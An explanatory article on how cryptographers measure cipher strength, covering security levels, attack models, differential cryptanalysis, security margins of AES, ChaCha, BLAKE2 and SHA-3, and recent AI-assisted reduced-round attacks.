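# How cryptographers judge the strength of a cipher: attack records, security margins and public competitions

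## What a cipher promises and what counts as an attack

Cryptography is the design of methods for keeping information secret and for showing that it is genuine. Cryptanalysis is the attempt to break those methods. A cipher uses a secret value called the key to turn a readable message (the plaintext) into an unreadable one (the ciphertext), and anyone who holds the key can turn it back. Online banking, messaging and software updates depend on a few standard designs, almost none of which has a proof of security. Stinson, in the textbook *Cryptography*, calls a system computationally secure if the best algorithm for breaking it needs at least some very large number of operations, but says nobody can prove that any known practical system meets this definition.

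Cryptographers instead have a history of attempts to break ciphers. They know who has attacked a design, how far the attackers got, what resources they needed, and often how the design compared with its rivals in a public competition. Understanding that history requires some vocabulary, starting with terms for the designs and what their designers claim.

### Primitives and rounds

Cryptographers call a basic building block a primitive. A block cipher encrypts a fixed-size block of data, typically 128 bits. The best-known example is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). A stream cipher, such as ChaCha, expands a short key into a long sequence of random-looking bits, which the sender combines with the message bit by bit. A hash function, which normally has no key, reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint (256 bits for SHA-256). Finding two files with the same fingerprint should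 be infeasible. In public-key encryption, the recipient publishes one key for encrypting and keeps a different one private for decrypting, so even strangers can send the recipient secret messages. A digital signature also uses a pair of keys. The signer signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one.

Block ciphers, stream ciphers and hash functions are symmetric primitives, and most of them work by repeating a fairly simple scrambling step called a round. AES runs 10, 12 or 14 rounds depending on key length, ChaCha runs 20, and the hash function SHA-3 runs 24.

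The mathematician Claude Shannon founded the theory of ciphers with his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He wanted a cipher to produce two effects, diffusion and confusion. Diffusion spreads the statistical patterns of the message over long stretches of ciphertext, so an eavesdropper needs a lot of ciphertext to detect them. Confusion makes the relation between the ciphertext and the key so complicated that a pattern is hard to use even once it is found. Shannon proposed achieving both by alternating two simple operations, a substitution of letters and a linear step such as adding neighbouring letters together. He compared this to repeatedly rolling out and folding pastry dough.

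A single round is easy to undo, because each bit of output depends on only a few bits of the key and an attacker can solve for those separately. After several rounds, every output bit depends on every bit of the key and message. Repetition also keeps the circuit or program small, and it lets analysts test attacks on versions with fewer rounds to measure a design's security margin. Aumasson (2019), in *Too Much Crypto*, argues that every sound design has a number of rounds beyond which more rounds add no security. Designers can only estimate that number.

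### The claim, in bits

Designers claim that no attack on their primitive takes much less work than the generic attack, which works on any design of the same size. For a cipher, the generic attack is exhaustive key search, which tries one key after another until one turns the ciphertext into something sensible. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, and on average the search finds the right one about halfway through. Cryptographers state the work that the best attack should need as a security level in bits, so 128 bits of security means that the best attack should need about 2^128 operations.

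It is worth doing the sum once. 2^128 is about 3.4 × 10^38. Suppose an attacker tests 10^18 keys a second, which is generous, since the largest supercomputers do something like 10^18 arithmetic operations a second and testing one key takes many operations. The full search then lasts 3.4 × 10^20 seconds. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so that is 1.1 × 10^13 years, or nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Each extra bit doubles the work, and the same machine gives very different answers at other levels:

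| Security level | Time for all trials at 10^18 a second |
|---|---|
| 64 bits | 18 seconds |
| 80 bits | 14 days |
| 100 bits | 40,000 years |
| 128 bits | 11 trillion years |
| 256 bits | about 4 × 10^51 years |

A long key guarantees none of this. Shannon made a similar calculation for the simple substitution cipher of newspaper puzzles, in which each letter stands for another. It has 26! keys, equivalent to about 88 bits, and Shannon estimated that a device testing a key every microsecond would need some 3 trillion years. (The figure should be about double that, as 26! is nearer 4 × 10^26 than the 2 × 10^26 in the paper.) Yet people solve these puzzles by hand. About 30 letters of ciphertext are enough to leave only one sensible solution, and with 200 letters, counting letter frequencies alone removes 12 of the 26 decimal digits of uncertainty about the key. The solver guesses part of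 the key, checks it and moves on to the next part. If every test could halve the number of remaining keys, about 88 tests would find the right one, instead of some 10^26. The length of the key therefore sets only an upper limit on a cipher's strength, and cryptanalysts look for attacks that take less work than trying every key.

Hash functions have two ceilings. Finding an input that produces one particular *n*-bit fingerprint takes about 2^*n* trials. Finding a collision, which is any two inputs that share a fingerprint, takes only about 2^(*n*/2). A room of 23 people has a better than even chance of containing a shared birthday because 23 people make 253 pairs. Similarly, *N* fingerprints make roughly *N*²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1 in 2^*n*, so a match becomes likely once *N* is near 2^(*n*/2). Cryptographers call this the birthday bound. It limits SHA-256 to 128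 bits of security against collisions, however good its design.

Public-key schemes need keys far longer than their security level, because mathematicians know much better attacks on them than trying every key.

### What the attacker has and what the attacker wants

The significance of an attack depends on what the attacker had to begin with. The weakest attacker sees only ciphertext. A known-plaintext attacker also has some messages together with their encryptions, which is easy to arrange in practice because so many messages open with predictable words. Shannon's "acid test" of a cipher with a small key was how hard it is to find the key from a small sample of message and matching ciphertext. Modern designers assume stronger attackers. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks the messages and gets them back encrypted, as can happen when a server encrypts text that a visitor typed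 in. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker submits ciphertexts and learns something about how they decrypt. A related-key attacker sees the cipher at work under several unknown keys that differ in a known way, such as by a single bit. Cryptographers disagree about how seriously to take related-key attacks, because a well-built system picks its keys at random and gives nobody such a relation.

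Attackers' goals vary just as widely. Recovering the key is the most damaging attack on a cipher, because the attacker can then read everything encrypted under that key. An attacker of a signature scheme tries to forge a signature on a message that the key's owner never signed. An attacker of a hash function looks for a collision or for a preimage, which is an input that produces a given fingerprint.

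The most modest attack is a distinguisher, which is any test that can tell a cipher apart from a function picked uniformly at random. Aumasson describes a symmetric primitive as a compact recipe for a function that should behave like a random one. A distinguisher may not reveal the key or any message. Some even assume the analyst already knows the key, and show only that the outputs form a pattern they should not. Researchers have found such distinguishers for 12 rounds of AES, more than the 10 that AES-128 uses, and Aumasson observes that nobody seems concerned.

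Analysts then measure the time, data and memory each attack needs. Time is the number of operations, usually counted in encryptions. Data is the amount of text the attacker must obtain from the victim, and memory is the storage the attack needs while it runs. An attack can need little of one and an impractical amount of another. MISTY1, a block cipher with 64-bit blocks that is included in an international standard, can be broken in only 2^70 operations, but the attacker needs the encryption of all 2^64 possible blocks under a single key. That is about 150 exabytes of data from one victim, and an attacker who had collected it could already decrypt any block under that key by looking it up.

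Memory is more often misjudged. Aumasson describes a hypothetical attack on a 128-bit key that needs 2^100 time and 2^99 memory. In time alone, it beats exhaustive search by a factor of 2^28, or about 270 million. But it is worse than exhaustive search overall, because an attacker who could build that much storage could instead build just 2^28 processors, divide the keys among them, and finish an exhaustive search in the same 2^100 steps. Published estimates also tend to assume that a random memory access is as fast as an addition, when it is typically orders of magnitude slower.

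### Why nobody can supply a proof

One cipher, the one-time pad, does have a proof of security. It adds a random key to the message, letter by letter, and the key is as long as the message. Shannon showed that this gives perfect secrecy, meaning that seeing the ciphertext leaves every possible message as likely as it was before. Each message has a key that would have produced that ciphertext, so no amount of computing helps an attacker. Shannon also showed that any system with perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages. To send a gigabyte this way, two people must already share a gigabyte of secret key. They also can't use the key twice, because combining two ciphertexts made with the same key cancels the key and leaves a mixture of the two messages, as the course text *Shannon's Theory of Secrecy Systems* points out.

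Practical ciphers therefore use short keys, which exhaustive search can always find in principle. Their security can rest only on how much work an attacker must do, and mathematics offers very little help in determining how much that is. An attacker who holds a few blocks of plaintext with their ciphertext can check a guessed key almost instantly by encrypting the plaintext and comparing the results, but finding the key seems to take impractically long. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can solve quickly, where "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Whether the two classes are the same is the P versus NP question, which Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported as still open on 3 December 2026. Key recovery is in NP, so if P equals NP, a fast method of finding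 keys exists for every such cipher. A proof that some family of ciphers resists all fast methods would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but it is hard to prove because a proof has to cover every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of neural networks in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. A proof would have to show that every possible setting of a network's weights fails. Fortnow sees no good approach and does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine".

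Two results from November 2026 give a sense of how far existing proofs are from what a cipher needs. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P versus NP that had been open since 1979. It concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers, and circuits that can only add and multiply. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that for a table with *n* rows such circuits need a size of at least about 2^((log *n*)^(4/3)), up to a constant in the exponent. This grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, but only slightly faster. With the constant set to 1 and 134 million rows, it comes to *n*³. A cipher's designer would want a bound that doubles with every bit of key and holds for ordinary computers, which can do much more than add and multiply. Fortnow concludes that the method does not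 reach that far.

The other result is the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It says that deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula in *n* variables can come out true takes time 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* above zero. Researchers based many other hardness results on it. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that he was not completely confident in a stronger version but thought nobody was likely to disprove it soon. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted both versions with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

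The algorithm claimed to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) did not weaken any cipher. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could hold. Theorems of this type describe how work grows as problems become very large, but a cipher's key has a fixed length, such as 128 bits. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not guarantee that AES is secure, because it would show only that some cases of some problems are hard, while a cipher needs nearly every key of a given length to be hard to find.

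Shannon saw two ways to gain confidence without such a proof. A designer can study the methods open to a cryptanalyst, describe them as generally as possible and build the cipher to resist them all. Or the designer can build the cipher so that breaking it would require solving a problem already known to be laborious, an argument cryptographers now call a reduction. Designers of public-key schemes usually take the second approach. Designers of symmetric primitives take the first, and Aumasson accepts that they therefore can't prove attacks won't get substantially better. Shannon had already noticed that designers often build a system to withstand every known method of attack, and somebody then invents a new one in response.

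### Kerckhoffs's principle and Schneier's law

If confidence in a design depends on attempts to break it, it matters who gets to try. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers used over the telegraph. One of them says that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, in which security must lie only in the choice of keys and everyone should treat the rest, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. Shannon also assumed that the enemy knows the system, and called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic". A leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design, because a user can change the key in a moment without replacing every device that contains the design.

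The principle tells designers to assume that the enemy has the design, but it doesn't require them to publish it. The reason for publishing comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's remark that anyone, amateur or expert, can create an algorithm that they themselves cannot break. The writer Cory Doctorow named this "Schneier's law" in 2004. (Aumasson uses the same name for a different saying, that attacks always get better.) In *Schneier's Law*, Schneier traces the idea to Charles Babbage in 1864 and adds that people offer their failure to break their own cipher as proof of its strength, when it may only reflect the limits of their skill. The only test he accepts is years of analysis by the best cryptographers available.

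Ordinary product testing cannot show that a cipher is secure, because a cipher with a fatal flaw still encrypts and decrypts correctly. Schneier's essay *Security in the Real World* contrasts the random faults that safety engineers plan for with an adversary who makes exactly the wrong thing fail at exactly the wrong time. Keeping the algorithm secret has not helped either. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* notes that many organisations designed algorithms in private, hoping nobody would learn how they worked, but outsiders reverse-engineered them and soon found the weaknesses.

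A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student in the early 1970s, Zimmermann devised a scheme that seemed unbreakable even by the best-equipped intelligence agencies. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in elementary codebreaking. He also recalled Brian Snow, a senior cryptographer at the US National Security Agency, telling him that he would never trust an algorithm designed by someone who had not first spent a long time breaking codes. When Zimmermann remarked that practically nobody in commercial cryptography met that standard, Snow agreed and said this made the NSA's job much easier.

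## Measuring a security margin from attacks on fewer rounds

Most published attacks on serious ciphers work only against weakened versions. Nobody can break all ten rounds of AES-128 in a way that threatens a user, so analysts remove rounds until they can break what remains. The security margin is the number of rounds in the full design minus the largest number they can break. If the best attack on a 10-round cipher breaks 7 rounds, the margin is 3 rounds, or 30 per cent of the design.

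The margin, which is the total number of rounds minus the number attacked, depends on which attacks the analyst counts. It also doesn't measure how much harder each extra round makes the attack. That depends on the method of attack, and the most important one for symmetric primitives is differential cryptanalysis. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, even calls nearly all the other methods forms of it.

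### Differential cryptanalysis

The attacker encrypts pairs of messages and follows the difference between them through the cipher. The difference is the XOR of two blocks, written ⊕, which has a 1 wherever their bits disagree. Using differences removes the key from much of the calculation. XORing the same unknown key *k* into two blocks *x* and *y* leaves their difference unchanged, because (*x* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*y* ⊕ *k*) = *x* ⊕ *y*. The attacker can also predict exactly how the difference changes in steps that only move bits around or combine them linearly, but not in the nonlinear step.

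In AES the nonlinear step is the S-box, a fixed table that replaces one byte with another. An attacker who knows only the difference between two input bytes can't be sure of the difference between the outputs, but some output differences are more likely than others. Nasr and Carlini explain in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* that, for any nonzero input difference, each output difference arises from 0, 2 or 4 of the 256 inputs. The best prediction is therefore right 4 times in 256, a probability of 2^-6.

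A trail is a prediction of the difference after every round. Its probability is roughly the product of the probabilities at each S-box. Given a trail with probability *p* that covers all but the last round, the attack goes like this:

1. The attacker obtains the encryptions of several times 1/*p* pairs of messages that have the trail's starting difference. If *p* is 2^-20, about four million pairs should include four that follow the trail.
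2. For each pair, the attacker guesses part of the last round's key, undoes that round and checks whether the predicted difference appears. If it does, that guess scores a point.
3. The correct guess scores with every pair that followed the trail, while wrong guesses score only by accident. The attacker keeps the highest scorers and finds the rest of the key by exhaustive search.

Each additional round multiplies *p* by another small number, so the data needed grows exponentially with the number of rounds. A cipher that can be broken in an afternoon with five rounds can be infeasible to break with eight.

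### Counting active S-boxes in AES

Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who designed AES, could put an upper limit on *p* before anyone attacked their cipher. An S-box is active if the difference entering it is not zero. Inactive S-boxes don't reduce *p*, because equal input bytes always give equal outputs. Each active S-box reduces *p* by a factor of at least 2^6, so the designers needed to make every trail pass through many of them.

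AES arranges its 16 bytes in a four-by-four square. A round sends each byte through the S-box, shifts the rows so that the bytes of one column end up in four different columns, and then mixes the four bytes within each column. If two inputs to the mixing step differ in a column, the number of differing bytes in that column before mixing plus the number after is at least five, so one differing byte always becomes four.

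The four-round trail with the fewest active S-boxes starts with one. Mixing spreads the difference to four bytes, the row shift moves these to four columns, and the next mixing spreads the difference to all 16 bytes. If the differences then cancel as the attacker hopes, only four bytes differ in the fourth round, for a total of 1 + 4 + 16 + 4 = 25 active S-boxes. No trail can have fewer, because the rule of five applies first to the bytes in a column and then to whole columns, which gives a minimum of 5 × 5.

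With 25 active S-boxes, the probability of any one trail over four rounds is at most 2^(-6 × 25) = 2^-150. AES has 2^128 possible blocks, which form 2^127 pairs with a given difference. An attacker who encrypted all of them would expect at most 2^127 × 2^-150 = 2^-23 pairs to follow the trail, so the chance that any pair does is at most about one in eight million.

This bound is proven, but it has three limitations. First, it limits each trail separately, while an attacker sees only the input and output differences and so benefits from every trail that connects them. *6 years after too much crypto* (Aumasson, 2025) cites a recent proof that the differences in 8-round AES are distributed almost ideally, which closes much of this gap. Second, multiplying the probabilities treats the rounds as independent, although all the round keys come from one key. Third, the bound assumes that the two messages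 are encrypted under the same key, so it doesn't cover related-key attacks.

The largest gap is that an attacker doesn't have to use a trail. A truncated differential specifies only which bytes differ, not by how much, and can be far more likely than any single trail. Other attacks don't use probabilities. If 256 messages agree in 15 bytes and take every value in the remaining one, the XOR of the 256 results after three rounds of AES is always zero in every byte. Daemen and Rijmen knew of this property from Square, an earlier cipher, and used it to attack six rounds of their own design in 2^72 operations. Derbez, Fouque and Jean report in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* that Ferguson and colleagues later cut that to 2^46. Published attacks reach seven rounds, even though the bound rules out useful trails after four.

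### The margins of four primitives

The table below covers attacks that recover a key or find a collision or preimage. An attack counts as practical if someone could carry it out with existing resources, including obtaining the data it needs. The figures for BLAKE2 and SHA-3 come from Aumasson's surveys.

| Primitive | Full rounds | Reached by any attack | Reached by a practical attack | How the figures moved |
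|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 7 rounds: 2^117 (2008), 2^99 (2013), about 2^90 (2026). 6 rounds: 2^72 (1998), about 2^45 (2000) |
| ChaCha20 | 20 | 7.5 | 5 | 7 rounds: 2^248 (2008), 2^148 (2025), 2^142 (2026). 6 rounds: about 2^127 (2016), 2^57 (2025) |
| BLAKE2b | 12 | 2.75, or 7.5 if the attacker may change the starting value | None of note | No meaningful progress since its release in 2012 |
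| SHA-3 | 24 | 6, on a variant with a short fingerprint | 5 | Practical collisions: 2 rounds (before 2011), 4 (2011), 5 (2017) |

The AES row leaves out the biclique attacks, which cover all ten rounds but save less than two bits compared with exhaustive key search. Counting distinguishers would change the table much more. The number of BLAKE2b rounds attacked would rise to 8.5, with a distinguisher that takes 2^474 operations. During the SHA-3 competition, a distinguisher taking 2^1024 operations reached 18 rounds of SHA-3's internal function, and its designers then increased the number of rounds from 18 to 24. Anyone who quotes a margin therefore has to say what kind of attack it refers to, since BLAKE2b's could be 9.25, 4.5 or 3.5 rounds.

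Rounds in different designs also do different amounts of work, so a margin of three rounds in AES is not equivalent to three in ChaCha. Expressing the margin as a percentage of total rounds helps a little. By the "any attack" column, the margin is 30 per cent for AES-128, 62 per cent for ChaCha20 and 75 per cent for SHA-3.

After several years of effort, cryptographers had produced real collisions for at most 2 rounds of Keccak, the design that became SHA-3. Dinur, Dunkelman and Shamir (2011), in *New attacks on Keccak-224 and Keccak-256*, found collisions for 4 rounds within minutes on one PC by combining a 3-round trail with a method for getting through the first round. Qiao, Song and colleagues (2017), in *New Collision Attacks on Round-Reduced Keccak*, extended the first-round method to cover one more round and reached 5 rounds in total. The practical record for the standard versions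 was still 5 rounds in November 2025.

Aumasson, Fischer and colleagues published the first attacks on ChaCha in 2008, in *New Features of Latin Dances*. Undoing ChaCha's last rounds exactly involves almost every bit of the key, so they ran experiments to find key bits that hardly affected the result and left them out of the guess. Later analysts refined this method, and by 2022 they had reduced the computation needed to attack seven rounds from 2^248 to about 2^221. Progress then sped up, with *Boosting Differential-Linear Cryptanalysis of ChaCha7 with MILP* reaching 2^206.8 in 2023 and another group reaching 2^189.7 a year later.

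Flórez-Gutiérrez and Todo (2025), in *Improved Cryptanalysis of ChaCha*, replaced the experiments with a calculation of which bits an attacker can ignore with the least loss. In one of their examples, the exact computation involves 57 key bits and 83 output bits. Their approximation uses 4 and 6, but by their count it needs about 72 times as much data. This reduced the attack complexity to 2^148.2 for seven rounds and 2^57.4 for six. Paul, Kundu and Chakrabarti (2025), in *A New Approach to Improved PNB-based Attacks on Reduced-round ChaCha and Salsa*, reduced the complexity of the older method to 2^167.9. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Differential-Linear Cryptanalysis of ChaCha Based on Bit Puncturing*, hold the current records, 2^142.08 for seven rounds and 2^242.02 for seven and a half.

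The seven-round attack improved by 27 bits in its first 14 years and by 79 in the next four, but the number of rounds that attackers can reach rose by only half a round over the whole period. A margin stated in rounds does not reflect the improvement in the seven-round attack. It also does not show how impractical the six-round attack is. A small cluster of graphics processors could perform the 2^57 operations in minutes, but the attacker also needs 2^55 blocks of output, about two exbibytes, and control over an input called the nonce. The table therefore gives 5 as the practical figure.

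### Seven rounds of AES

The seven-round meet-in-the-middle attack on AES-128 shows how such records improve. The attacker splits the cipher into one round at the top, four in the middle and two at the bottom. They precompute every possible behavior of the middle rounds, then guess enough of the key to strip off the outer ones.

Hüseyin Demirci and Ali Aydın Selçuk supplied the basic idea in 2008. The attacker considers 256 messages that, on entering the middle rounds, agree in 15 bytes and take every possible value in the remaining one. Taking one byte of each message as it leaves those rounds gives a list of 256 bytes. Of the 2^2048 possible lists, four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200, because 25 bytes of internal state determine the whole list. The attacker stores all of these in a table, then guesses the outer key bytes and uses them to compute a list from the real ciphertexts.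 If the guess is correct, the list will be in the table, and if not, it almost certainly won't be. But building a table of 2^200 entries takes far more work than trying all 2^128 keys, so the attack was of no use against AES-128.

Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir shrank the table in 2010. They recorded how often each value occurs in a list but not the order. One unknown key byte affected only the order, so it no longer mattered. They also stored lists only for messages that belong to a special pair. The two messages in such a pair differ in 1 byte, then 4, 16, 4 and 1 as they pass through the middle rounds, the same pattern as in the trail that involves the fewest S-boxes. At most 2^32 differences can reach the central S-boxes from above and 2^32 from below. Each combination fixes on average one value for every byte, so the central state has 2^64 possible values instead of 2^128.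 This makes the table smaller, but the attacker has to encrypt enough messages for such a pair to turn up. The attack required about 2^116 each of time, data and memory.

Derbez and colleagues noticed in 2013 that the same pattern also restricts the other bytes that determine a list. Ten bytes turned out to be enough, or eleven in a version that needs less data. The cost of that version works out as follows:

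- The attacker asks for 2^41 groups of 2^64 chosen plaintexts, or 2^105 in all. Each group contains about 2^127 pairs.
- In a pair of the right kind, 12 of the 16 ciphertext bytes must agree. This happens by chance with probability 2^-96, so about 2^72 of the 2^168 pairs remain.
- For each remaining pair the attacker must guess nine key bytes, four at the top and five at the bottom. The pattern leaves only about 2^8 candidates for the four at the top and 2^8 for four of those at the bottom. The ninth byte can have any of its 2^8 values. That makes 2^24 guesses per pair and 2^96 altogether.
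- Computing the list for one guess takes 1,280 S-box lookups, as much as 8 encryptions. The total is 2^99.

This remained the best result at that amount of data for 13 years. In July 2026, Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, at the AI company Anthropic, published an improvement that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found. The improvement removes the need to guess the ninth byte.

Earlier attackers still had to guess that key byte because an S-box stands between it and the table. Let *a* be the value of the byte leaving the middle rounds for one reference message, and *b* its value for another. The table contains the difference *d* = *a* ⊕ *b*. From the ciphertexts, the attacker can compute only S(*a*) ⊕ *κ* and S(*b*) ⊕ *κ*, where S is the S-box and *κ* is the unknown key byte. XORing the two removes *κ* but leaves S(*a*) ⊕ S(*b*), not *d*, so earlier attackers guessed *κ* and undid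 the S-box.

The AES S-box is not an arbitrary table, however. It takes the inverse of a byte in a number system with 256 elements, applies a linear map and adds a constant. If the attacker undoes the linear map on S(*a*) ⊕ S(*b*) and inverts the result, a few lines of algebra turn it into

*g* = *a*² · *d*⁻¹ ⊕ *a*.

The attacker's list is therefore the table's list with every entry inverted, multiplied by one unknown number and shifted by another. The attacker only needs a fingerprint of the list that multiplication and shifting don't change. XORing two entries cancels the shift, and taking suitable ratios of sums of powers cancels the multiplier. Claude named this the Möbius bridge.

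The number of guesses falls from 2^96 to 2^88, a factor of 256. Computing the fingerprint the simple way takes about 2^19 lookups, which would cancel the entire gain. Nasr and Carlini report shortcuts that reduce this to 1,690 lookups, for a total of 2^91.4 encryptions. Further savings bring the total to 2^89.3, though these savings depend more on how one counts operations. Compared with 2^99, the attack is roughly 200 to 800 times faster.

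The margin is still three rounds. The attacker still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, and obtaining them now takes far more work than the computation, so Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that the attack's overall complexity has not improved by that measure. A version that balances time, data and memory reduces the largest of the three from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5. An attacker cannot repeat the trick on a second byte, because every other unknown byte passes through the column-mixing step, which destroys the simple relation. Nobody can run an attack of this size, so Nasr and Carlini ran the whole attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key and had a computer check a proof that wrong guesses rarely match.

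### LEA and Serpent

Two other results from the same project changed the practical figure rather than the theoretical one. LEA is a 24-round block cipher for small devices. The best previous attack on 13 of its rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 work. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a 13-round attack that recovers the key from fewer than 2^30 plaintexts in under an hour on a desktop computer. The model also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, for which published work had needed more than 2^70 pairs and 2^90 decryptions.

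These are much bigger gains than the one on AES, and they are easier to believe because anyone with the code can test whether an attack recovers a random key. The LEA result doesn't change a margin counted from the best attack of any kind, because analysts could already break 13 rounds in theory. If only practical attacks count, LEA now has a margin of 11 rounds. The searches cost little for a research group, so more results like these are likely on ciphers that few people have studied.

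Aumasson nevertheless expects no AI model to break an established symmetric primitive. He argues that designers try to remove every pattern that would allow a simpler description of the cipher, and that analysts have already explored differential attacks extensively. He considers the attack Mythos found on AES less significant than its failure to find a stronger one. The Möbius bridge is a small exception to his first point, because it exploits algebra that the designers deliberately put into the S-box, partly to make the S-box provably strong against differential cryptanalysis.

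### How many rounds are enough

In 2009, after researchers found related-key attacks on AES-192 and AES-256, Schneier proposed a rule of thumb that a designer who can break *n* rounds of a cipher should specify 2*n* or 3*n*. He wanted 16 rounds for AES-128 instead of 10, and 28 for AES-256 instead of 14. ChaCha20 roughly meets this rule and SHA-3 has more rounds than it requires. AES-128 has far too few, since attacks break seven rounds and the rule therefore requires at least 14.

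Aumasson argues the opposite in *Too Much Crypto*. Designers entering a competition choose a high number of rounds because they fear an attack that would eliminate their design. Years later, when analysts understand the design much better, nobody lowers the number, because the people with the expertise to question it have no incentive to promote faster cryptography. He proposed 9 rounds for AES-128, 8 for BLAKE2b, 8 for ChaCha and 10 for SHA-3. ChaCha and SHA-3 would then run about two and a half times as fast. He wanted enough rounds that no attack would ever come close to being practical, even if a theoretical one existed.

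Schneier and Aumasson disagree largely about which attacks reduce the security margin. Schneier counts every round that anyone can break in theory. Aumasson regards any attack that needs more than 2^100 in time or data as permanently impossible, so he doesn't count one with a complexity of 2^242. ChaCha8 therefore has a margin of half a round by Schneier's count and at least two rounds by Aumasson's.

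Aumasson reviewed his proposals in November 2025 and judged that all of them had passed. He had found no meaningful progress in attacking AES, BLAKE2 or SHA-3, and no published attack on ChaCha8. Daniel J. Bernstein, who designed ChaCha, considers eight rounds too risky. He has long been more cautious about such numbers than most, and in 2007 he predicted that future cryptographers would consider even 128-bit keys uncomfortably risky.

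Recent attacks on ChaCha give Bernstein's caution some support. In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson expected attacks on modern primitives to level off, and between 2008 and 2019 the exponent for the best seven-round attack had fallen only from 248 to 235. It has since fallen to 142. None of these attacks is usable, and one on eight rounds at 2^250 would not be either. But the forecast of diminishing returns was wrong for this cipher, and the case for eight rounds depended partly on it. Aumasson's paper also describes a design with too few rounds. Kravatte, a relative of SHA-3, used as few as four rounds in some places and was meant to provide 128 bits of security. Analysts found an attack whose time, memory and data were all around 2^65 or less.

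Twelve rounds is a common compromise. The European stream-cipher competition eSTREAM recommended 12 for Salsa20, ChaCha's predecessor. Discussing a proposed software patch to allow ChaCha with fewer rounds, Neves (2018), in *crypto*, wrote that every attack so far seemed to stall at 8 rounds, and that 12 left a somewhat better margin than AES has. That still holds, with a margin of 4.5 rounds out of 12. Keccak's designers have published a 12-round version of Keccak. According to a reader's comment under Aumasson's review, the programming language Go uses 8-round ChaCha to generate random numbers, and a widely used Rust library uses 12 rounds. Aumasson does not expect the standards themselves to change, and a change would hardly matter for AES, since modern processors already run it so fast that removing one round brings no real gain.

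### Bad news or a failed attack

Aumasson considers most papers that announce a "new attack" on a cipher with fewer rounds, such as seven-round AES, to be negative results in disguise. Journals rarely publish failures, but an analyst who fails to break a full cipher can remove rounds until an attack works and publish that. The paper then shows that competent people spent a long time on the design without breaking the full cipher. To Aumasson, the worst sign is a design with no published attacks at all. The Keccak Team, which designed SHA-3, seems to agree, since its *Third-party cryptanalysis* collects other people's attacks on its work.

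This interpretation fits the AES result well. Analysts first reached seven rounds in 2000, and 25 years of new ideas have reduced the computation the attack needs without producing a significant attack on eight rounds. It fits ChaCha less well, because an improvement of 79 bits in four years suggests that earlier analysts had missed something substantial. Whether an attack is bad news for the full design depends on how much it improves on earlier attacks and whether its method can be extended.

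The measured margin also depends on how good the earlier attacks were. *Multidimensional Linear Cryptanalysis of AEGIS* (Liu, Tian and Yang, 2025) describes AEGIS-128L as a fast cipher built from the AES round function, with a target of 128 bits of security. The cipher scrambles its starting state for 10 rounds. The best earlier published test on its visible output detected a pattern after 2 rounds and needed every permitted input. In December 2026 Meta reported that several AI models, working over a few weeks, had extended the test to 4 rounds with only 65,536 encryptions (EconoTimes, *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher*, 2026). The test requires the attacker to choose an input that real systems don't let anyone choose, and the full cipher showed no weakness.

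AEGIS-128L had appeared to have a security margin of 8 rounds out of 10, better than that of AES, but AI models reduced it to 6 with a modest change to the test, varying a different part of the input. The choice of which part to vary clearly affected the result, yet automated tools with their usual settings had rated the options as equal. Meta therefore asked whether some published security assessments measure the strength of the cipher or the limits of the tools, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta用AI测试AEGIS-128L加密算法* (2026), a Chinese news report.

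## Telling practical attacks from theoretical ones

Cryptographers use "attack" for any method that beats the generic attack in theory. The term covers both the break of 13-round LEA, which runs on a desktop computer, and the best result on seven rounds of AES-128, which nobody will ever run. Anyone deciding whether to keep using a cipher needs a finer classification of attacks.

### Grading an attack

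In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson grades a primitive by the best attack on it:

| Grade | Cost of the best attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzed | More than the generic attack, once memory has a price | 2^100 time and 2^80 memory against a 128-bit key |
| Attacked | Less than the generic attack, but impossibly high | 2^220 against a 256-bit key |
| Wounded | Near enough that an improvement could make it practical | 2^100 |
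| Broken | Affordable now or in the near future | 2^80 |

The attack in the first row is worse than exhaustive search, because 2^80 processors in place of the memory would finish the search in 2^48 steps. Processors cost more than memory cells, but not by nearly enough to change the result. Aumasson thinks only the last two grades call for a response. Users may want to replace a wounded primitive, depending on what they are protecting and for how long, and must replace a broken one.

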